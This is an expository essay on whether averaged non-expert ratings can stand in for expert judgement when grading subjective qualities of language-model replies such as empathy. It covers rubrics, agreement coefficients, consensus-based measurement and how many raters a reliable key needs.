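# Grading keys for subjective qualities of AI outputs: when non-expert ratings can stand in for experts

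## Grading keys, subjective qualities and who counts as an expert

Some qualities of a language model's output, such as empathy, coherence and good style, have no answer sheet. To grade them, a developer needs people whose judgement can serve as the standard, and qualified people are few and expensive. For example, a team scoring a chatbot's replies for empathy might have three trained specialists for a few hours and several hundred ordinary raters for several weeks. The specialists' scores carry more authority, but they only have time to score a small fraction of the replies. The ordinary raters can score every reply several times, but it is far from clear that their scores would mean the same thing. Psychologists who faced this problem with tests for people developed consensus-based measurement, which uses the combined judgement of a large group as the standard instead of an expert answer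 sheet. Whether the team can use this method depends on what it is trying to measure and whom it would accept as a judge of the result.

### Four ways to record a judgement

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared how experts, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and language models scored 200 supportive conversations. In one of their examples, a user of a mental-health forum had written about being alone, and a stranger's answer included the question "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?"

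A crowdworker gave this answer a 2, on a scale from 0 to 2, for exploring the writer's experiences and feelings. That score is a single label, meaning one person's verdict on one output. Three experts each gave the answer a 1. They found its question superficial and thought it pushed the effort of support back onto the person who needed it. If the team decides that 1 is the correct score, and settles the correct scores for a few hundred other answers in the same way, it has a grading key that it can use to judge graders or new outputs.

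A key covers only the outputs in it, so a grader needs a rubric for the rest. A rubric is a set of written criteria with a description of each level. The team's rubric might give a 2 only to questions about something the writer mentioned, and a 1 to questions that would fit anybody's post. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts them by how finely they divide the judgement. A grader gives one overall judgement with a holistic rubric, a separate score on each dimension with an analytic rubric, and a yes or no on each of many small propositions with an atomic rubric. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses atomic rubrics. Lawyers and finance professionals wrote 10 to 30 true-or-false criteria for each question and gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10. According to Chen and colleagues,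 the atomic form fits most naturally where facts or instructions can be checked item by item. Empathy seldom can be, so most empathy questions call for a rating of degree.

In a preference vote, the rater picks the better of two outputs instead of scoring them. *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work, relies on such votes. People from the relevant occupation ranked pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. The answer to the lonely writer might win against a colder one and lose against a warmer one, and neither result would establish how empathic it is. Akyürek and colleagues similarly find public preference rankings coarse and hard to interpret.

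The 0, 1 and 2 above form a rating scale, an ordered set of scores in which each point, or at least each end, has a stated meaning. Kumar and colleagues studied conversations rated on scales of three, five and seven points. One five-point question asks how far the supporter validated the partner's emotions, from "not at all" to "very much". Another asks how far the supporter dismissed them, so a higher score is worse. Most of the seven-point questions ask the rater to predict a reaction, such as how understood the recipient would feel after reading the message.

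Researchers commonly use two statistics to compare raters. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A chance-corrected agreement coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa, measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) point out in *Criteria for performance evaluation* that a correlation cannot distinguish accurate answers from answers that are off by a constant amount. For example, if non-experts score every reply exactly one point higher than experts do, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly.

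Kumar and colleagues use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts much more than a 4 against a 5. The choice of statistic can reverse a finding. When only exact matches count, their experts averaged 63.9 out of 100 on the three-point questions and 32.0 on the seven-point ones. By weighted kappa, the experts agreed better on the seven-point questions, with 0.60 against 0.46 on the three-point ones.

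### What people mean by "subjective"

People call empathy subjective for at least three reasons. The question may be vaguely worded, judging empathy may take skill, or people may legitimately want different things from a reply. Each creates a different problem for a grading key.

When a question is worded vaguely, even people who know the subject well disagree on the answer. The three experts in the empathy study agreed closely on whether an answer explored the writer's situation (a median kappa of 0.76) and on whether a supporter encouraged a partner to elaborate (0.69). Both judgments depend on whether somebody asked a question, and what kind. The same experts agreed poorly on whether an answer communicated an understanding of the writer's feelings (0.29). A rater could look for understanding in a paraphrase, the tone or a well-aimed piece of advice, and the wording doesn't specify which.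 The remedy is to word the question more precisely, because adding raters only averages the answers to several different questions.

A clear question can still require expertise to answer. In another conversation, a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", and the experts marked it as dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as everybody's. Four crowdworkers read it four different ways, as validation, encouragement to elaborate, understanding and dismissal. Among the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, 48% had at least one crowdworker who saw validation or understanding in them, while no two experts split that way. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, since each conversation had only three of them but could have as many as eleven crowdworkers. Under the experts' theory of empathic communication, the question has a right answer, and practice helps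 people find it.

Some disagreements persist even when the wording is clear and the raters are skilled. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, gave three certified psychiatrists a detailed rubric and a 90-minute practice session, then had each rate the same 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales. Agreement was poor on every scale. On empathy, only about a fifth of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies.

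Interviews suggested why. On the scale for boundaries, one psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and pointed towards professional help. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2. Neither had misread the scale, and neither would defend the 3 that comes from averaging their scores. A sample of three is too small to show how common each view is among psychiatrists, but it is enough to show that qualified experts can apply different standards while using the same rubric.

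The empathy team can use a small test to find out why its specialists disagree. The specialists score a couple of dozen replies, then discuss the ones they scored differently. Defining a term will resolve some disagreements, and others will end when one specialist points out something the others missed. Any that remain probably reflect differences in what the specialists want from a reply.

### Who counts as an expert

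A novice has little experience of the quality in question, an intermediate rater has some, and an expert has a great deal. Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, call the middle group journeymen, a term from the skilled trades. The non-expert panel consists of the novices and intermediate raters whose scores go into a key. Most of the team's several hundred raters would be novices, and the few who had volunteered on a helpline would be intermediate. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, deliberately used intermediate raters. Three clinical experts wrote a scheme for scoring counselling replies, and graduate students in clinical programmes applied it.

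"A great deal of experience" is a weak definition of an expert. Researchers also look for a credential, consistency, and proven accuracy, and a person can have some of these without the others.

Credentials and experience are easy to check, and colleagues trust them. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops in which 123 life-science experts rated one another's expertise and then answered factual questions from their field. The peer ratings correlated with years of experience (0.49 to 0.84) but barely with accuracy. Before the groups discussed the questions, the correlations with accuracy ranged from −0.39 to 0.22, and none was statistically significant. Negative values here mean that more highly rated experts gave more accurate answers.

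Status may still have some value. No workshop had more than 25 people or ten questions, and nine of the twelve correlations, counting a second round after discussion, were in the direction expected if status were a useful guide. But this is still a weak basis for choosing a judge by status.

A formal qualification can also be linked to accuracy when long experience is not. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, clinicians with a relevant formal qualification did best, at 85% correct, while years of work made no significant difference. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, in which participants judged whether published findings would hold up, found no link between accuracy and education, publications or experience, but a moderate correlation with scores on a numeracy test. None of these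 studies asked people to rate empathy, and all of them had correct answers to mark people against, which the empathy team lacks.

Weiss and colleagues work on a test for that situation. A good judge, they reason, gives different scores to different things and similar scores to the same thing on a second look. Their index, called CWS, is a ratio:

CWS = variation between items ÷ variation between repeated scores of the same item

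Both quantities are mean squares, the standard measure of spread in an analysis of variance. Suppose a rater scores three replies twice, some days apart, and gives 2 and 2 to the first, 3 and 4 to the second, and 5 and 5 to the third. The mean square between replies is 4.5 and the mean square within replies is about 0.17, so the ratio is 27. A rater who gives 3 and 4 to the first, 4 and 3 to the second, and 4 and 4 to the third gets a ratio of 0.5.

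The first rater is clearly responding to something, but it may not be empathy. A rater who scored replies by their length would also get a high ratio. Weiss and colleagues accept that a high ratio is necessary for good judgement but does not guarantee it. When they tried the index on tasks with known answers, its ranking of people correlated 0.46 with their accuracy in mental arithmetic and 0.68 in golf putting.

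Proven accuracy would settle who counts as an expert, and Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against doing without it. They give the example of an astrologer, whose reasoning may be consistent and even eloquent but have no link to performance. For empathy, the closest thing to a true answer is perhaps how the recipient felt on reading the reply, and a team might reasonably doubt whether that is the standard it wants.

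Legree and colleagues go further and argue that some fields have no experts. They imagine writing a vocabulary test for American colonists before Noah Webster's dictionary. Professors of English at Oxford and Cambridge had the credentials, but they were unlikely to welcome American innovations in words and spelling. A broad sample of colonists would have been a better authority.

Because there are so many criteria for expertise, researchers apply the term "expert" loosely. Brown and colleagues noted in 2021 that incumbents, supervisors, customers and even novices have served as "subject matter experts" for situational judgement tests, which describe a situation and ask how good each of several responses would be. Researchers who study language models also use the term loosely. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), the eight experts who scored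 tutoring replies for qualities such as caring were four undergraduates and four doctoral students, with an average of 35 months' tutoring experience.

Kumar and colleagues used three of their paper's own authors as experts. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them, so some of the agreement between those two may come from shared training. Badawi and colleagues distinguish experts from graduate reviewers in their protocol, but they list the reviewers' 5,324 judgements as expert evaluation when comparing their benchmark with earlier ones. These choices don't invalidate the results, but they mean that "agrees with experts" can refer to agreement with a professor or with a second-year student, and readers have to check which.

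### Why experts are scarce

Specialists are expensive and, more seriously, slow. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of an expert oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. The physicians who prepared *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, were expected to need about 80 hours for 80 cases, with 30 minutes to create each case and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers. They were paid about 860,000 yen in total. Graders for *GDPval* took over an hour on average per comparison.

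So panels stay small, typically three psychiatrists or three professors. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) relied on three people with psychiatric training for 1,000 conversations. Many projects use no specialists. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) cites an overview of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, in which only 28% of the studies used domain experts.

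A company with enough money can assemble a larger panel. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals, and ByteDance Seed, which produced *Xpertbench* (2026), used more than 1,000, screened by credentials, an exam and a trial piece of work. But these efforts mostly avoid qualities like empathy. ByteDance Seed excluded tasks that relied on subjective preference, and Akyürek and colleagues asked for criteria on which a majority of readers should agree. A model judge, which is a language model prompted to score outputs, costs far less than any of these people, but somebody still has to supply the key for checking its scores.

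If each of the empathy team's three specialists has four hours and needs three minutes per reply, all three can score the same 80 replies. That may be enough to check someone else's scores, but it will not cover the thousands of replies the team has to grade.

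## Why the average of many non-experts might match an expert panel

Legree and colleagues treat expertise as accumulated experience. Newcomers to a field have each met only a few relevant situations, and different ones, so they disagree with experts and with each other. Experts have met most of the relevant situations, so their experience largely overlaps and their opinions converge. If this is right, each non-expert's opinion contains some of what the experts know, mixed with errors that differ from person to person. Averaging many such opinions should remove most of the errors and leave the knowledge.

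Legree and colleagues don't set this out as a list, but for the empathy team their argument comes to four premises:

1. A common standard exists. Each reply deserves a certain score, and the deserved score doesn't depend on who is rating.
2. Non-experts perceive the standard in part, so they tend to give higher scores to replies that deserve them.
3. Their remaining errors are independent of each other and centre on zero for each reply.
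4. The panel is large.

The deserved score can be defined as the average that a very large number of qualified experts would give. Nobody will ever collect this average, but it lets us define a rating's error as its difference from the deserved score. Suppose a reply deserves a 3 on a five-point scale and five people give it 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Four of the ratings are wrong, two of them by two points, but the average of all five is exactly 3. Random errors like these differ from rater to rater and cancel in an average. If all five people had given the reply a 4, they would have had a shared error, and the average would also have been one point too high.

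### How weak raters can make a strong key

Legree and colleagues take the mathematics from Romney and Weller (1984), in *Predicting informant accuracy from patterns of recall among individuals*, who predicted how accurate people's recall was from how far they agreed with one another. For any two raters A and B,

correlation between A and B = (A's correlation with the truth) × (B's correlation with the truth)

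where "the truth" means the full set of deserved scores. To see why, put everyone's scores in standard units, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A novice whose scores correlate 0.4 with the truth then gives each reply 0.4 times its true score plus an error. The truth accounts for 0.4², or 0.16, of the variance in the novice's scores, and error accounts for the other 0.84. Two such novices make unrelated errors, so they have only the truth in common, and their scores correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Two experts who each correlate 0.8 with the truth agree at 0.64.

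Ratings can be useful even when the correlation between raters is only 0.16. Suppose a team adds up the scores of 30 novices. Each score includes 0.4 times the true score, so the sum includes 30 × 0.4 = 12 times the true score, which has a variance of 144. Some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and their total variance is only 30 × 0.84 = 25.2. The truth therefore accounts for 144/169.2, or 85%, of the variance in the sum, and the sum's correlation with the truth is the square root of that, about 0.92. The average has the same correlation, because dividing by 30 doesn't change it.

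For three experts, the truth contributes a variance of (3 × 0.8)² = 5.76 and the errors contribute 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. The truth accounts for 84% of the variance, and the correlation is again about 0.92. Thirty novices have matched three experts. (The general version of this calculation is the Spearman-Brown formula.)

By the same relation, the two averages would correlate with each other at 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. If the team compared a 30-novice key with its three specialists' average and found a correlation of 0.85, it would have no reason to conclude that the novices were less accurate, because the specialists' average contains just as much error.

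The relation also works in reverse, so we can estimate how good raters are without knowing any right answers. Suppose A correlates 0.32 with both B and C, while B and C correlate only 0.16 with each other. The only positive values that fit are 0.8 for A and 0.4 each for B and C, so A is the expert. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed this idea for anthropologists, who often don't know the correct answers to the questions they ask people about a culture.

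Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they knew, using 41 students' responses to 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. Their version of the relation assumes that a student either knows an answer or guesses. After a correction for lucky guesses, the share of questions on which two students match should equal the share one knows times the share the other knows. They estimated each student's knowledge from these matches alone, and the estimates correlated 0.93 with estimates from the students' actual marks. They then pooled the answers, giving more weight to the students who seemed to know more, and the pooled key was right on 39 questions.

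This is good evidence that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold. But general knowledge questions have right answers that students pick up from many sources, and empathy may be a less favourable case for averaging.

The figures of 0.4 and 0.8 are also only illustrations, and 0.8 may be too high for experts. Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists agreed poorly on empathy, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.2 between one psychiatrist's ratings and another's. That implies each psychiatrist's ratings correlated about 0.45 with whatever standard they shared, and the average of all three correlated about 0.65 with it. A non-expert panel could match that average fairly easily, but the average is itself a poor measure of empathy.

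### Objections to the four premises

**A common standard.** For some qualities, there may be no correct answer against which to measure a rater's error. Psychologists have disputed this about emotional intelligence tests, which ask, for example, what emotion a face conveys. *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence*, by Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, responds to critics who doubted that such questions had correct answers. The psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries are a clear example of the problem.

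Romney and colleagues offer a partial check on whether raters share a single standard. If they do, one underlying pattern should explain most of the agreement between raters, and every rater should be positively related to it. Among their 41 students, the main pattern accounted for about five times as much variation as the next one. Two camps with opposite standards would usually produce a strong second pattern, or leave some raters negatively related to the main one. But the check only detects a divided panel, so it would miss a case where several hundred lay raters all agree that a stock phrase sounds warm and every specialist finds it empty.

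Legree and colleagues would reply that in some fields society's opinion is the only standard, as it was for the vocabulary of the American colonists. That preserves the premise but changes the claim, because if the public's opinion is correct by definition, there is no separate expert standard for the average to match.

Averaging helps only if novices can at least partly perceive the quality they are rating. If their scores have no correlation with the truth, the average of a million novices has none either. If the correlation is 0.1, the average of 30 novices reaches only about 0.48, and the team would need about 570 of them to reach 0.92.

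Legree and colleagues argue that intermediate raters, at least, should perceive quite a lot. Although an expert has broader experience than any one intermediate rater, a large group of them may have broader experience than a single expert. The group's members have probably met nearly every kind of situation between them. Legree and colleagues compare this to an old theory that intelligence is the sum of many small connections, and that different people lack different ones. They conclude that many intermediate raters might hold more information than a few experts.

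This may be true, but an average can lose much of what some raters know. Suppose 6 raters out of 30 recognise a reply as subtly dismissive and give it a 1, while the other 24 don't notice and give scores scattered around 3. The average is 2.6, which is far from 1 but still lower than it would have been without the 6, so it reflects some of their knowledge. If the other 24 mistake the dismissal for validation and give the reply a 4, the average is 3.4, which hides what the 6 recognised. The breadth argument therefore depends on how the uninformed raters score, which is the subject of the next premise.

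**Independent errors that centre on zero.** I think this is the weakest premise.

Raters who work separately can't copy each other, but they can still make the same mistake because they grew up with the same films, manners and stock phrases. For example, the one question that Romney and colleagues' pooled key got wrong asked students to judge whether Burton was the last name of the star of *Spartacus*. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students answered "true", perhaps because Richard Burton had starred in other films about the ancient world. More students like them would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

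Raters' average error on each reply matters, not just their average error across all replies. If they score every reply one point too high, the ranking of the replies stays the same. If they overrate only the replies that contain a certain kind of cliché, the ranking changes, even if they underrate other replies by enough to make their average error zero.

Errors also tend to go in one direction near the ends of a rating scale, since nobody can overrate a reply that deserves a 5. Suppose 40% of a panel recognises what each reply deserves and the other 60% guesses, with guesses that average 3. A reply that deserves a 5 then averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8, and one that deserves a 1 averages 2.2. Adding more raters won't widen this range. The team could still use the key to rank replies, because they stay in the right order, but a 3.8 from the panel would not be equivalent to a 3.8 from a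 specialist.

**A large panel.** Size reduces random error and does nothing else. For a single reply,

expected squared error of the average = (shared error)² + (spread of individual errors)² ÷ number of raters

Suppose the raters share an error of half a point and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The expected squared error of their average is 0.25 + 0.048, or about 0.30, with 30 raters and about 0.25 with 300. The team pays for ten times as many ratings to reduce the squared error by about 15%. But the standard error, the usual measure of an average's precision, falls from 0.22 to 0.07, so the key looks three times as precise.

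### Four ways that ratings could change with expertise

Whether non-experts have a shared error relative to experts depends on how ratings change as people learn. Legree and colleagues drew four possibilities, each with separate rating curves for novices, intermediate raters and experts. The table below restates them with invented numbers for a reply that experts rate 3 on a seven-point scale. Each cell gives the average rating ± the standard deviation.

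| What changes with expertise | Novices | Intermediate raters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Only the average | 5 ± 1.2 | 4 ± 1.2 | 3 ± 1.2 |
| B. Only the spread | 3 ± 1.8 | 3 ± 1.2 | 3 ± 0.6 |
| C. Both, at every stage | 5 ± 1.8 | 4 ± 1.2 | 3 ± 0.6 |
| D. The average up to the intermediate stage, then mainly the spread | 4 ± 1.8 | 3 ± 1.2 | 3 ± 0.6 |

In picture A, experts have learned that the reply is worse than it looks. Their ratings vary as much as novices' do, but around a different value, so averaging more non-experts will not produce the experts' average. Picture C has the same problem. The experts' closer agreement makes their own average more precise but doesn't improve the non-experts' average.

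Picture B is the ideal case for consensus-based measurement. Novices' ratings have the right average but are noisier than experts', so the team can make up for less skill by using more raters. The number needed grows with the square of the spread, so if novices' ratings have three times the experts' spread, the team needs nine times as many novices as experts for the same precision.

Legree and colleagues first assumed that averages, spreads or both might change with experience. They settled on picture D after finding that non-expert and expert averages were nearly the same on several Army and emotional intelligence tests. They reasoned that complete novices have little or no basis for their answers and respond almost at random, so their average differs from the experts'. Once people have some experience, their average is about right, and more experience mostly makes them more consistent.

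Intermediate raters are therefore the most valuable non-experts in picture D. The average of twelve intermediate raters with a standard deviation of 1.2 is as precise as that of three experts with a standard deviation of 0.6, and both averages centre on 3. The average of a thousand novices would be very precise but would centre on 4. An equal mix of intermediate raters and novices would centre on 3.5, so adding novices to a good intermediate panel could make the key worse. If the empathy team thinks picture D is right, it should look for more people like its helpline volunteers before it looks for more raters in general.

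Who counts as a novice is less obvious, though. The least experienced people in one of the Army studies were cadets, who had hardly served, but Legree and colleagues point out that they had dealt with authority, obedience and caring for others all their lives. Ordinary raters have likewise comforted friends and been comforted, so many of them may be intermediate raters of empathy without any training. But the crowdworkers who saw validation in dismissive remarks had presumably had such experience too, and it didn't help them recognize that the remarks were dismissive.

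The same panel could fit picture B on one question and picture A on another. Legree and colleagues admit that they have little to say about which kinds of question produce which picture. The team can't tell from the non-experts' ratings alone either, because the ratings can have the same spread whether or not their average is right, so it has to get some expert ratings and compare.

### Whether an average can be a standard of excellence

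Many people find it odd to use an average to define the best judgement, because an average seems to describe what is typical and an excellent judge is by definition atypical.

According to *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025), the developers of the MSCEIT, a well-known emotional intelligence test, first argued that the general public's consensus could identify correct answers because emotional expression and language had evolved. Critics objected that a key based on this consensus might fail to identify people who were especially good at understanding emotions. The developers then recommended averaging the answers of experts who had responded separately. For the new version of the test, instead of averaging, eight psychologists consulted manuals of published research, discussed the questions they disagreed on, and dropped those without a clear answer.

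In *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*, Barchard and Russell show how badly a consensus key can treat a minority. They imagine a picture of a face that 60% of people call sad and 20% call scared. If the key gives 1 point for the most popular answer and 0 for any other, the people who chose "scared" get nothing, which is absurd if they are the experts. Alternatively, the key can score each answer by the share of people who chose it, so "sad" earns 0.60 and "scared" earns 0.20. Barchard and Russell prefer this method because it isn't systematically biased against smaller groups, but in this example the experts would still score lower than the people who chose "sad".

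*Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests* (MacCann, Roberts and colleagues, 2004) found these two the most promising of the five kinds of consensus scoring it compared on two parts of the MSCEIT. But a better scoring rule doesn't resolve the deeper doubt about whether the tests measure an ability. Legree and colleagues list tests of practical intelligence among those scored by consensus. *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (Gottfredson, 2003) raised a similar doubt about the theory behind those tests, arguing that the theory's main empirical claims rested on selective reporting.

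The best reply to the objection about averages is that the average of many people's judgements can be much more accurate than the average person's judgement. In the example above, the average novice's judgements correlate 0.4 with the truth, while the novices' average correlates 0.92. A member of the panel would need to be better than the experts to beat the novices' average. Similarly, the students got about 30 of the 40 questions right on average, and their pooled key got 39.

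Even very small groups can do this. Romney and colleagues picked two strong students and two weak ones, whose marks work out to 36, 36, 27 and 25 out of 40. The key pooled from these four was right on 37 questions, one more than either of the strong students. The weighting mattered a great deal here, because the four split two against two on ten questions, where a simple majority vote would have given no answer.

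People who are better judges than the panel members can also score higher against the panel's average. Another novice's ratings would correlate about 0.37 with the 30-novice key, an expert's 0.74 and a perfect judge's 0.92, so the key puts them in the right order. Similarly, on an Army leadership test, cadets and lieutenant colonels had nearly identical average ratings, but individual lieutenant colonels still scored higher than even the best quarter of the cadets.

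The objection still has some force for the very best graders. A grader who reproduced the panel's average exactly, mistakes included, would correlate 1.0 with the key and score higher than the perfect judge. A model judge trained on ratings from the same kind of people could do this fairly easily. Where the panel shares an error, a grader loses marks for seeing what the panel missed. The original MSCEIT was less precise for people of high ability than for people of low ability. This fits the critics' worry, but it isn't strong evidence for it, since a test with too few hard questions would show the same pattern.

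How much this matters to the empathy team depends on what it wants to find out. An average could well provide a key that is right about most replies, which is what the team needs to tell kind replies from cold ones. But distinguishing a very good reply from one that only sounds very good requires judgements that most of its panel may be unable to make.

### Taught knowledge, new knowledge and divided groups

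Legree and colleagues accept that their method has limits, most clearly with knowledge that people get from formal teaching. Their argument relies on people picking up different pieces of a subject through experience. A course teaches the pieces in a fixed order, and people who haven't taken it may know none of them. They note that asking students about topics their class hasn't reached is unlikely to yield much. They studied only subjects that people learn largely by experience, such as supervising soldiers and choosing a safe driving speed.

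Judging empathy probably involves both common and specialist knowledge. Most adults have some idea of whether a reply would comfort them, but few could say whether a reply to someone in danger asks the questions that a clinical protocol requires. Averaging their guesses would not reveal the protocol. The team could reasonably have its large panel judge whether replies are comforting and its specialists judge whether they follow the protocol.

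Legree and colleagues also expect non-expert averages to match expert opinion less well when expert opinion changes, or when new information reaches experts and non-experts unequally. Suppose new research persuaded specialists that a common form of reassurance does harm. For some years, the public's average would still reflect the specialists' old opinion. A key made before the change would also be out of date, even if specialists had made it.

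Finally, they concede that when groups are divided, an average would hide the disagreement that a researcher most needs to understand. Their example is the question of whether the United States should have invaded Iraq. They suggest studying why the groups differ, and perhaps scoring the same answers against more than one standard. They don't settle whether this could work when the groups are in open conflict.

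## How many raters a key needs and how to combine their ratings

If the empathy team tries a non-expert key, it has to choose how many people will score each reply and how to combine their scores. The raters will probably disagree a lot, but the key can still be good. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) asked 80 people whether various questions called for an opinion or a value judgement. The raters' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.21. But about 16 people rated each question, and Kraus and Kroll used the average ratings. Averages from another 16 people of the same kind would correlate at roughly 0.8 with the first ones.

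The 0.21 measures agreement between individual raters. The 0.8 estimates the reliability of their average, meaning how closely another panel of the same kind would reproduce it. A key consists of averages, so their reliability matters most. In an extreme case from *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated the accuracy of the same six items. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.31, and the average of all 265 had a reliability of 0.99.

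### Three coefficients and how they mislead

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC for one rater = reply variance ÷ (reply variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

Rater variance is high when some raters are much harsher than others. The remaining variance includes effects such as one rater's dislike of one reply. If the variance is 0.16 between replies, 0.20 between raters and 0.64 for the remainder, the ICC is 0.16.

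This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* used it for three evaluators' scores of 132 chatbot answers to dental patients. If the team only wants to rank replies, and every rater scores all of them, differences in harshness don't affect the ranking. The team can then leave out the rater variance, and the ICC rises to 0.16/0.80, or 0.20.

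An ICC depends on how much the replies vary as well as on the raters. If the team chose a more varied set, with a reply variance of 0.84, the ICC would reach 0.50 with the same raters making the same errors. The team could raise its ICC by adding a few insulting replies to the sample.

Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha share a different form:

coefficient = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

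Weighted kappa compares two raters and calculates chance agreement from each rater's mix of scores. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines alpha using chance agreement calculated from all raters' pooled scores. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. Kraus and Kroll recommend it when several people rate but not everyone rates everything, which is likely to be the team's situation.

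Both coefficients can be very low when most scores are the same. Suppose two raters mark 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable. They both accept 90, and each rejects five that the other accepts. They agree on 90% of the replies, but two people who each reject 5% at random would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tried Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently. Its unweighted form gives about 0.89 for the same 100 replies.

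The two answers differ so much because they suit different purposes. The raters agree that most replies are acceptable but have not agreed on a single bad one. A team that wants a key for telling good replies from bad should take the −0.05 seriously, but it should also collect more bad replies before blaming the raters, since ten disputed cases are very little evidence. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends reporting the raw percentage as well, which makes this situation easy to spot. The gap can be large even for good judges. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the best of 21 model judges matched 84.9% of the labels on one benchmark, with a kappa of 0.51.

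A constant difference between raters lowers weighted kappa and alpha but doesn't affect a correlation. If one rater scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both coefficients are only about 0.71, which is too low if the team only wants to rank replies.

### Counting raters

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average from the reliability of one rater, *r*, and the number of raters, *n*:

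reliability of the average = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The table applies it to the novices of the previous section, whose scores correlated 0.16 with each other. The last column, the square root of the reliability, is the correlation between the raters' average and the deserved scores if the raters have no errors in common.

| Raters per reply | Reliability of the average | Correlation with deserved scores |
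|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 48 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The first raters add much more reliability than later ones. Ten raters give a reliability of 0.66, while going from 48 to 100 raters adds only 0.05. This fits the finding by psychologists that 30 to 40 raters are enough for tests of people.

The formula can be turned round to give the number of raters for a target reliability, *R*:

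*n* = *R* × (1 − *r*) ÷ (*r* × (1 − *R*))

Reaching a target of 0.90 requires 48 raters if *r* is 0.16, 21 if it is 0.30, and 171 if it is 0.05. The team should therefore run a pilot to estimate *r* before hiring all the raters. If clearer wording raised *r* from 0.16 to 0.30, the team would need fewer than half as many ratings.

*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (Kara and Işık, 2026) shows how much *r* can vary within one study. Three neurosurgeons scored 90 chatbot answers for patients recovering from back surgery. For overall quality, the ICC was 0.524 for one surgeon and 0.768 for the average of three, so three raters were nearly enough. The corresponding ICCs for relevance were only 0.154 and 0.353, so three were far too few.

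*Better Together* tested a rubric for intelligence reports and found that the average of two raters' scores had a reliability of 0.498, rising to 0.608 with three raters and 0.897 with fifteen. The Spearman-Brown formula, applied to the two-rater figure, predicts 0.88 for fifteen. This match isn't independent proof of the formula, because the ICC of an average uses the same algebra, but the results do show that a modest panel can produce reliable average scores even with a difficult rubric.

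The formula assumes that additional raters resemble the existing ones and make unrelated errors. It counts errors that raters share as part of the truth, so a very reliable key can still be wrong.

Which raters score which replies also matters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) criticises earlier sample-size calculations for treating each item's ratings as independent of the rest, when most people rate many items. One harsh person can lower dozens of scores. If the team assigns a different ten people to each reply, some replies will get harsher raters by chance. With the rater variance of 0.20 used above, this alone moves the averages by about 0.14 points, compared with a typical difference between replies of 0.4. Having the same ten people score every reply removes this problem from the ranking, but it limits how many replies can be scored.

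### Finding out where the error comes from

Spearman-Brown treats all error as something that more raters will reduce. A generalizability study tests this by splitting the variance into its sources. Suppose a pilot panel scores every reply on three criteria, such as warmth, understanding and respect. An analysis of variance might divide the total of 1.00 like this:

| Source | Variance | Example |
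|---|---|---|
| Replies | 0.16 | Some replies are better overall |
| Raters | 0.20 | Some raters are harsher |
| Criteria | 0.04 | High scores are rarer for respect |
| Reply × rater | 0.22 | One rater particularly likes one reply |
| Reply × criterion | 0.06 | A reply is warm but disrespectful |
| Rater × criterion | 0.04 | One rater is harsh only about respect |
| Everything else | 0.28 | A rater has a lapse of attention |

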